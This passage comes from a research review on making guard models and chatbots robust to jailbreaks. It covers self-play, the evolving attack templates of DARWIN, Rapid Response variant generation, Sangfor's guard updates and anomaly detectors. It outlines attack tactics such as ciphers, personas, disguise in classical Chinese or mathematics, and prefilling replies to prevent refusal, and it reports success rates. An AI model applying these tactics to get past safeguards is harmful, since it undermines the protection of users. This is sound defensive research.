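| Static attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 98.3% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 95.5% |
| Static attacks and instructions | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play and instructions | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 96.9% |

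Training with self-play protected the model better than training on static attacks did in nearly every test, but the model also refused a few more harmless jailbreaks. Against "Do Anything Now" templates, static attacks worked just as well as self-play when instructions were mixed in. Self-play's advantage was largest on WildJailbreak, where each prompt combines several tactics.

Self-play changed who wrote the attacks and when, and it used about 50% more training examples, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. Liu and colleagues also ran search programs against the finished model. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% against the original model to 10.8%, and AutoDAN's fell from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Liu and colleagues didn't compare these rates with those for the model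 trained on static attacks.

### Templates that evolve

The most useful evidence comes from *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which an attacking program and a guard model take turns to improve. The program stores each attack strategy as a reusable template, and its pool of strategies grows from 50 to 200 during training.

New strategies come from public sources, from combining and mutating old ones, and from revising those that failed. A strategy enters the pool only if it isn't too similar to the existing ones and succeeds at least 80% of the time against a small test model. The program can apply up to three strategies to a request, one after another, so 200 strategies allow about eight million sequences.

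In each round, the program disguises both harmful and harmless prompts. It makes up to 20 attempts on each, stops when the current guard gets the label wrong, and otherwise keeps the last attempt. Another model then discards any disguised prompt that no longer asks for the same thing. The guard trains on what remains, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(G_\theta(\tilde{x}),y)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(G_\theta(x),y)\bigr]$$

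where $G_\theta$ is the guard, $x$ is the plain prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is its disguised version, and $\ell$ is the usual penalty for giving the correct label too low a probability. Both terms use the same label $y$. The next round starts from the updated guard.

Qi and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and ran 20 rounds of 500 examples, for a total of 10,000, the same number as in the running example. Only 500 were disguised harmful prompts. Another 4,500 were disguised harmless prompts, and the other 5,000 were the plain versions.

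The finished guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts on nine public benchmarks, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard and 89.0% for the next best guard. About two fifths of the gain over Qwen3Guard came from one benchmark, S-Eval, where the rate rose from 52% to 90%. On JailbreakHub, which contains prompts collected by Shen and colleagues, the rate rose from 80.4% to 95.2%.

They also trained four variants with the same budget and the same number of examples:

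| Attacks used in training | Strategies | Average share caught |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard) | none | 84.7% |
| Static set, made by the final attacker | 200 | 89.6% |
| Made during training, fixed pool | 100 | 90.3% |
| Made during training, fixed pool | 200 | 92.5% |
| Growing pool, no feedback from the guard | up to 200 | 91.7% |
| Growing pool, with feedback (full system) | up to 200 | 95.0% |

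The second and fourth rows use the same 200 strategies and differ mainly in when the attacks were made. Making them during training added 2.9 percentage points. Going from 100 to 200 strategies added about as much, 2.2 points. Growing the pool without feedback from the guard was no better than having all 200 strategies from the start, so the last improvement seems to depend on adapting the attacks to the guard's current weaknesses. Qi and colleagues list a single random seed for training, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

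Many of these benchmark prompts are plain requests, so a separate test is more relevant to unseen attacks. Qi and colleagues kept whole families of attack out of the system and built a fixed test set from 100 requests and 30 strategies in those families. The attacks got past an early guard 54% of the time and the final one 26% of the time. The final figure was 38% without feedback from the guard, and 49% when the pool stayed at 50 strategies. Remaking attacks from the same 50 templates therefore did little to improve defence against unseen families, and most of the gain came with new strategies and with feedback on which of them worked. The test didn't include the guard trained on the static set.

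A guard or chatbot can also become robust only to the opponent it trained with, as R2D2 did with GCG. MAGIC and LSA also train an attacker and a defender together, though their defenders are chatbots. DARWIN's attacking program succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests against the released versions, within 60 tries per request.

### A comparison nobody seems to have made

To test whether search programs produce better training data than people do, a researcher could train one copy of a model on requests wrapped in human-written templates and another on the same number of iteratively generated attacks. The underlying requests, the replies and the share of harmless prompts would have to match. The researcher would then test both copies on the same attacks, from families absent from both training sets. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind.

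Some studies have compared automated sources with one another. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trained six copies of a small Gemma model, each on attacks from a different automated method, and tested every copy against the attacks from all six. The copy trained on attacks from the method designed for variety was the most robust to the other methods' attacks, and none of the other copies was robust to that method's attacks. This suggests that a varied source makes better training data than one whose attacks merely succeed often, but none of the sources was a collection of human-written templates.

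*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) similarly trains a model to refuse one method's attacks and then tests it on another's. Of its four methods, Rainbow Teaming is the closest to a template collection, because it varies its attacks across a preset list of styles. Adding a set of real templates to this design would come close to the missing experiment. Obidov and colleagues had equal numbers of human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks, but they trained on both together.

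### The price of fresh attacks

A computer can put 500 requests into 20 templates in a moment. Generating attacks during training takes much longer, although the extra time varies widely. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on static attacks. DARWIN may make up to 100,000 attempts to produce its 5,000 disguised prompts, or more if the filter rejects some. Generating new replies is slow even when the attacks are fixed. Han and colleagues needed about 16 hours to train their three models with the new method, compared with about 20 minutes for fine-tuning.

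Generated attacks can also drift so far from the original request that its label no longer applies. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, the share of rewrites that still matched the original label fell to about 60%. Copying the original labels to those rewrites would mislabel about 40% of them.

Another model could check each rewrite for drift, but a disguise that hides a harmful request from a guard model may also hide it from the checker, which would then discard some of the most useful attacks as harmless. Some of the apparent drift in the experiment by Liu and colleagues may likewise have been successful disguise. DARWIN's filter compares each rewrite with the original, which should make it easier to tell drift from disguise.

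A guard needs to train on disguised harmless prompts as well as disguised harmful ones. When Qi and colleagues left the harmless training prompts undisguised, the share of harmless JailbreakBench requests that the guard passed fell from 80% to 59%. When they left out harmless prompts altogether, the share fell to 25%, and the guard blocked about two fifths of a set of questions about everyday physical common sense. Both changes also made the guard catch more harmful prompts.

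An attacker that learns from success may also settle on one style. DARWIN's program chooses each follow-up strategy using a table of preferences, which it updates after every attempt:

$$T_{ij}\leftarrow T_{ij}+0.1\,\bigl[\,r+0.5\max_k T_{jk}-T_{ij}\,\bigr]$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the preference for using strategy $j$ after strategy $i$, and $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The program then rescales the preferences to add up to 1. With 200 strategies, each follow-up starts with a 0.5% chance. A single success raises that to about 9.5%, while a failure lowers it only to 0.48%. An early lucky success can therefore strongly influence later attacks, although the steady supply of new strategies counteracts this.

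When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against an unchanging defender, 86% of its attacks relied mainly on the same tactic, out of 35 that Jiang and colleagues had listed by hand. In self-play, where the defender also learned, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6 instead of 1.9. The learning defender may not fully explain this difference. A tactic does stop working once the defender has learned to refuse it, but Tava's attacker lost more than a third of its variety even though its defender was learning too. The self-play attacker also reasoned privately before writing each attack, and when Liu and colleagues removed that step, its attacks were the least varied of all.

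## How can training data reach beyond the known templates?

A developer without the budget to run a search for attacks throughout training can still prepare for new ones in four ways. A language model can write variants of each attack already collected, or it can infer the rewriting rules behind a technique and apply them to new requests. Developers can also plan a dataset so that its subjects, wording and tactics all vary, or train a detector to flag unusual prompts without using any jailbreaks. All four approaches have caught attacks that were absent from training, but catching a really new technique has often required a few examples of it.

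### A thousand variants of one attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some jailbreaks will always get through, and that the developer can spot a successful attack afterwards from the harmful reply. It then measures how well a defence stops similar attacks after being given only a few examples.

Their program gives Llama 3.1 70B one observed attack and a different harmful request. The model summarises the attack's strategy, then writes a prompt that applies it to the new request. As in HarmAug, the researchers write the start of the model's reply so that it doesn't refuse. They made 1,000 attempts for each strategy. Each variant has its own wording, so a guard can't recognise it from an exact piece of text, as it could with a fixed template.

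The experiment covered six strategies:

- PAIR
- requests nested in tables or code
- instructions to add a warning instead of refusing
- long prompts full of harmful example answers
- conversations that escalate gradually
- ciphers

Peng and colleagues also prepared an altered version of each strategy for testing only. For example, they replaced the ciphers with Morse code and added misspellings and random characters to PAIR's prompts. The training set and the two test sets used different harmful requests.

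They compared five defences, all of which used the variants:

| Defence | How it works | Result on altered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Llama Guard 2 trains on the attacks, their variants and ordinary prompts | Best overall |
| Text patterns | A model writes search patterns that match attacks but not a set of harmless prompts | Much worse than on the original attacks |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier learns from the prompts' embeddings | Much worse than on the original attacks |
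| Guard with examples | The guard reads the five most similar known attacks before judging a prompt | Held up better than the patterns or embeddings |
| Added reminder | A model writes a short safety reminder to add to the prompt | Sometimes better than on the original attacks |

After seeing one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered versions. These figures are averages over the chatbots GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The text patterns also cut the rate on the original attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but they generalised much less well to the altered versions. Peng and colleagues also tested larger numbers of examples, including 5 and 25, and found that more examples generally lowered the success rate further.

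Much of the improvement came from the variants. The attack success rate over both test sets was 12% when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the observed attacks, and about 1.3% when it trained on 1,000 variants per strategy. The two training sets were the same size, so the difference came from the new prompts and not from more training. The variants also roughly halved the attack success rate for the text patterns and the embedding classifier, but hardly helped the added reminder. Writing the variants with the strongest model instead of the weakest lowered the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though not every step up in model strength helped.

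However, the altered attacks were similar to the ones in training. The guard had been trained on some form of every strategy, and on two other encodings before it encountered Morse code. The experiment therefore shows that a guard can keep up with attackers who modify a known attack, but not that it can stop a new kind of attack.

The variants' labels are also less reliable than those of wrapped requests. In one variant that Peng and colleagues present as a failure, the model was supposed to ask how to build a bomb but asked how to build a device that warns people of an emergency. A guard trained on that prompt with a harmful label learns to block a harmless question.

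A bigger concern is that the guard could have learned to flag the attacks' style alone, because the harmless half of the data came from ordinary WildChat conversations and included no harmless versions of the six attacks. Refusals on WildChat hardly rose, but Peng and colleagues point out that this may be partly because the guard had trained on WildChat prompts. They didn't separately test harmless requests written in the style of the attacks.

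Even a perfect rapid response comes after the first successful attacks. Peng and colleagues therefore consider it better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to cases where a single answer could do great damage.

### Learning the rules of a new technique

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has updated its 1.7-billion-parameter guard model since April 2026. An update starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm that a new threat gets past the guard. They then describe the threat in writing and collect at least 30 examples.

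If the threat is a new jailbreak technique, a language model works out rewriting rules from the examples. For a technique that disguises requests in classical Chinese, it found four, covering archaic grammar, allusion, a literary or scholarly setting, and ornamental phrasing. The program then takes a plain request $s$ from a pool of more than 100,000 labelled requests and applies one or more rules $o_1$ to $o_k$ in turn:

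$$x = (o_k \circ \cdots \circ o_1)(s), \qquad \text{label}(x) = \text{label}(s)$$

This works like a template whose parts can be combined in different ways. Four rules can form 15 combinations, even ignoring order, and the model can apply each rule using many different wordings. Another model checks that each rewritten request still fits its label.

Each update produces about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless, and applies the same disguise rules to both halves. Between 20% and 30% of the harmless requests are difficult cases that differ from harmful requests only in intent.

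The guard then trains on only some of these examples. The current version of the guard labels each example eight times, and the program keeps every example that the guard ever gets wrong or is unsure about. It adds a smaller number of easy examples, mostly with the label that the guard already handles better, so that the hard ones don't push the guard too far in the other direction. For role-play jailbreaks, training on the 2,235 selected examples gave an F1 of 98.4, almost the same as training on all 4,000. Training on the hard examples alone was worse. The paper gives an F1 of 89.4 for that version, but this repeats its true-positive rate, and the other figures imply about 93.6.

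The role-play update shows that harmless training examples can greatly reduce false positives. The original guard caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play prompts in the test but flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones. After the update, it caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. The test deliberately included harmless prompts that an earlier guard had flagged, so 66.9% was not the original guard's usual false-positive rate.

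Before release, Sangfor checks the retrained guard on the new threat and on every earlier one. The guard passes if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has not fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the program generates new data. If it fails in any other way, it gets a round of reinforcement learning that concentrates on its mistakes. If the guard fails the check twice for the same threat, that threat goes to the security staff.

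The paper follows six updates, three for jailbreak techniques and three for harmful subjects that the guard had not covered. These are the F1 scores for the jailbreak techniques:

| Technique | Original guard | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

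The guard learned each technique well once it had examples, but the earlier updates did little to prepare it for the next one. Five updates raised its score on requests disguised as mathematics by about 11 points, and the update that trained on those requests then raised it by another 28. The reinforcement learning stage of the role-play update improved the guard's scores on all five threats it had trained on, but lowered its score on mathematical disguises from 73.2 to 68.7.

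The rules carried over better within a technique. Sangfor also tested the guard on published attacks of the same three kinds that were not in its training data. Calculating from the F1 scores, the matching updates raised the share of these attacks it caught from 60% to 89% for classical Chinese, from 80% to 96% for role-play and from 63% to 86% for logical notation. These test sets contained no harmless prompts, so they don't measure how often the guard flagged such prompts by mistake.

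The six updates caused few lasting regressions. The guard's scores rose by 0.1 to 3.0 points on five general safety tests and fell by 0.2 on OpenAI Moderation, where they had dropped by 4 points during an update about gambling and then largely recovered. The release rule covers only the earlier threats, so it wouldn't have blocked an update that caused a larger drop on a general test. It also compares each version only with the one before, so small losses could build up over many updates. The published scores also appear to have been used for the release decisions, which would bias them slightly upward.

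An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did everything by hand. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generated the examples were weak in that language. The method therefore needs a model that can produce the disguise. It also handles only single requests or exchanges, not attacks spread over a conversation.

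### Planning variety in advance

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) designed a training set to anticipate new attacks by varying its vocabulary, harmful purposes and jailbreak tactics.

Wu and colleagues begin with 14 categories of harm. For each category, an uncensored model writes a scenario, a character who fits it, and other characters connected to the first. It then writes harmful requests in each character's voice, so a politician and a hacker ask for different things in different words. Removing near-duplicates and requests that Llama Guard 3 classifies as harmless leaves 26,311 plain requests.

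To add tactics, they disguise each request with six published jailbreak methods, which use ciphers, computer code, less common languages, the past tense, personas, and nested scenarios with reworded requests. They pick one of the six versions at random and keep it if it gets past Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting set has 18,773 prompts, each paired with a safe reply from GPT-4o-mini.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 prompts from this set and, separately, on 3,000 from each of six existing datasets. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply got the highest harm score. Averaged over seven tests, the success rate was 38% without this training, 10% with the best existing dataset, from Jiang and colleagues, and 7% with the new one. One of the seven tests came from the new dataset itself, and Jiang and colleagues' dataset led to a lower success rate on two of the others.

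They then reduced one kind of variety at a time. Simplifying the vocabulary of the plain requests, or selecting 3,000 that resembled one another, gave an average attack success rate of 19%, compared with 12% for a random selection. Compared with training on all 14 categories of harm, training on only two made the model slightly safer in those two but less safe in the others.

For tactics, they used the same underlying requests and compared one jailbreak method with the mixture of six. Three of the tests are the most informative:

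| Training data | ASR, "Do Anything Now" prompts | ASR, JailBreakV | ASR, AdvBench requests with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 45% | 44% |
| Past tense only | 30% | 28% | 49% |
| Nested scenarios only | 26% | 24% | 36% |
| Six methods | 20% | 19% | 9% |

The mixture did best by far on the requests with personas, but it was the only training set that included the persona method. Training on the past tense gave no protection against personas. The "Do Anything Now" prompts and JailBreakV, another public collection, are better tests of unseen attacks. On those, the mixture's success rates were 5 or 6 percentage points lower than the better single method's.

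Even this smaller advantage may not come entirely from variety. The mixture contained only attacks that had succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, and Wu and colleagues mention no such filter for the single-method sets. The mixture's prompts got harmful answers from Mistral 7B 83% of the time, while no single method exceeded 48%. Since each prompt uses one method, an unfiltered mixture couldn't have had a higher success rate than its best method. The filter must have made the attacks stronger, and stronger attacks may be better training data regardless of their variety.

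The dataset also contains no harmless requests written in the form of jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues report that the trained model became more helpful, but the WildJailbreak experiments suggest that it may refuse such requests.

### Detectors that train on no jailbreaks

A detector could also learn what ordinary prompts look like and treat anything unusual as a possible attack. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried this on models that answer questions about images.

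They first train a small classifier on each layer of the model's internal activations to distinguish plain harmful prompts from harmless ones, using only 100 of each. For a new prompt, the classifiers produce a list $S$ with one estimated probability of harm per layer. A second network, called an autoencoder, learns to compress these lists and reconstruct them. It trains on 320 harmless prompts, so it should reconstruct their lists accurately and make larger errors on unfamiliar ones. The detector uses the size of the error as its warning score:

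$$\delta = \lVert \hat{S} - S \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{S}$ is the reconstruction.

The detector's average AUROC across six kinds of attack absent from its training data was between 0.97 and 0.98 on the three models tested. Changing the source of the plain harmful prompts made little difference. But when Liang and colleagues set the detector to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, it caught between 49% and 76% of attacks, depending on the model. It caught no MML attacks, which hide a request in a puzzle of mirrored text and scrambled words.

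With a looser threshold, set so that about 10% of harmless prompts would exceed it, the F1 score on MML was above 90 for all three models. The threshold therefore matters as much for MML as for the SAA attack.

In *SelfGuard*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a detector without real harmful prompts. They start with 239 harmless pairs of images and questions, then mismatch the image and text, insert a harmful concept from a list drawn from safety policies, or add a manipulative format such as a template. The detector learns to give the altered pairs higher warning scores, so it sees text that resembles a jailbreak but no actual attacks. Its AUROC was about 0.98 on each of three public test collections.

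Unlike training on adversarial benign prompts, this training treats a harmless question in a manipulative template as suspicious. As one would expect, the detector raised some false alarms, flagging 7% of harmless role-play prompts and 18% of harmless prompts with alarming words. On a harder set that included template-style instructions and long or complicated questions, it flagged 20% of harmless prompts while catching 99% of attacks. The other detectors in that comparison flagged between 27% and 40% of the harmless prompts.

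Both teams tested only models that take images as well as text, and there are reasons to expect weaker results on text alone. A text-only detector can't look for a mismatch between image and text, and when Jing and colleagues left that signal out, the AUROC fell to between 0.89 and 0.93. Liang and colleagues found that their models could separate harmful from harmless prompts by the fourth layer, compared with about the tenth in text-only models, and they suggest that the images help.

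The evidence from text-only models is mixed. MTK, which also relies on plain prompts, missed many attacks once Tehabsim and colleagues set its threshold using real users' prompts. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that flags text jailbreaks as unfamiliar inputs and then trains on them. The guard flagged 96% of jailbreaks and needed a median of two updates to block all of them.

Sangfor got much weaker results from AdaptiveGuard when comparing it with Sangfor's own system. For four of Sangfor's six threats, AdaptiveGuard flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples as unusual. It flagged none of the examples of the other two threats, false claims about territory and dangerous safety advice, because they were written in ordinary language and had no strange wording to detect.

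Attackers may also learn to make a jailbreak look ordinary to the detector. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Jing and colleagues tested attacks designed to do that.

### A budget for 20 templates

Suppose the developer with 500 harmful requests and 20 templates can afford to train a text-only guard on 10,000 prompts. The original plan was to wrap every request in every template, which would use the whole budget on harmful prompts with 20 fixed wordings. The experiments favour a different plan:

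| Training data | Prompts | Measured effect behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, 500 harmful and 500 harmless | 1,000 | Adding plain requests to jailbreak data cut the ASR on plain requests from 20.8% to 3.1% (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Harmful variants, 175 for each template | 3,500 | Variants instead of repeated copies cut the ASR from 12% to 1.3% (Peng and colleagues) |
| Harmless variants, 175 for each template | 3,500 | Adding harmless jailbreaks cut the ASR on "Do Anything Now" prompts from 44.3% to 16.0% (Jiang and colleagues) |
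| Reserve for the next new technique, half harmless | 2,000 | F1 on mathematical disguises reached only 68.7 after five other updates, then 97.0 after its own (Sangfor) |

The effects come from different models and tests, so the developer can't add them together. They support including each kind of data but don't show that these proportions are the best.

Every template gets an equal share of the training data because Wu and colleagues got better results from six jailbreak methods than from one, using the same underlying requests. Using only the template that currently works best would lose that advantage.

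The reserve is the hardest part to justify in advance. Without it, each template could have 225 harmful variants instead of 175. Peng and colleagues found that more variants generally helped, so 175 will probably work less well, but they give exact success rates only for no variants and for 1,000 per strategy. The case for the reserve is that Sangfor's guard gained 28 points once it was trained on mathematical disguises. The reserve has room for 1,000 harmful variants of one new technique, as many as Peng and colleagues made from a single example, and 1,000 harmless ones.

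If training is the main expense, the developer can generate more prompts than needed and train on a selection, as Sangfor does. Its selected sets for role-play and gambling contained 56% and 69% of the original examples and did about as well as the full sets, or slightly better. At those rates, the developer would generate between 10,000 and 12,500 variants to select the 7,000 for training. Selection saves little if the main expense is generating and checking prompts.

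A detector for unusual prompts can be trained quickly and without any jailbreak examples. Liang and colleagues trained theirs in 14 seconds. For a text-only guard, the results so far are too uneven to justify blocking every prompt that such a detector flags. The developer could instead have people review the flagged prompts. They might find the first example of a twenty-first template, which would be a reason to use the reserve.
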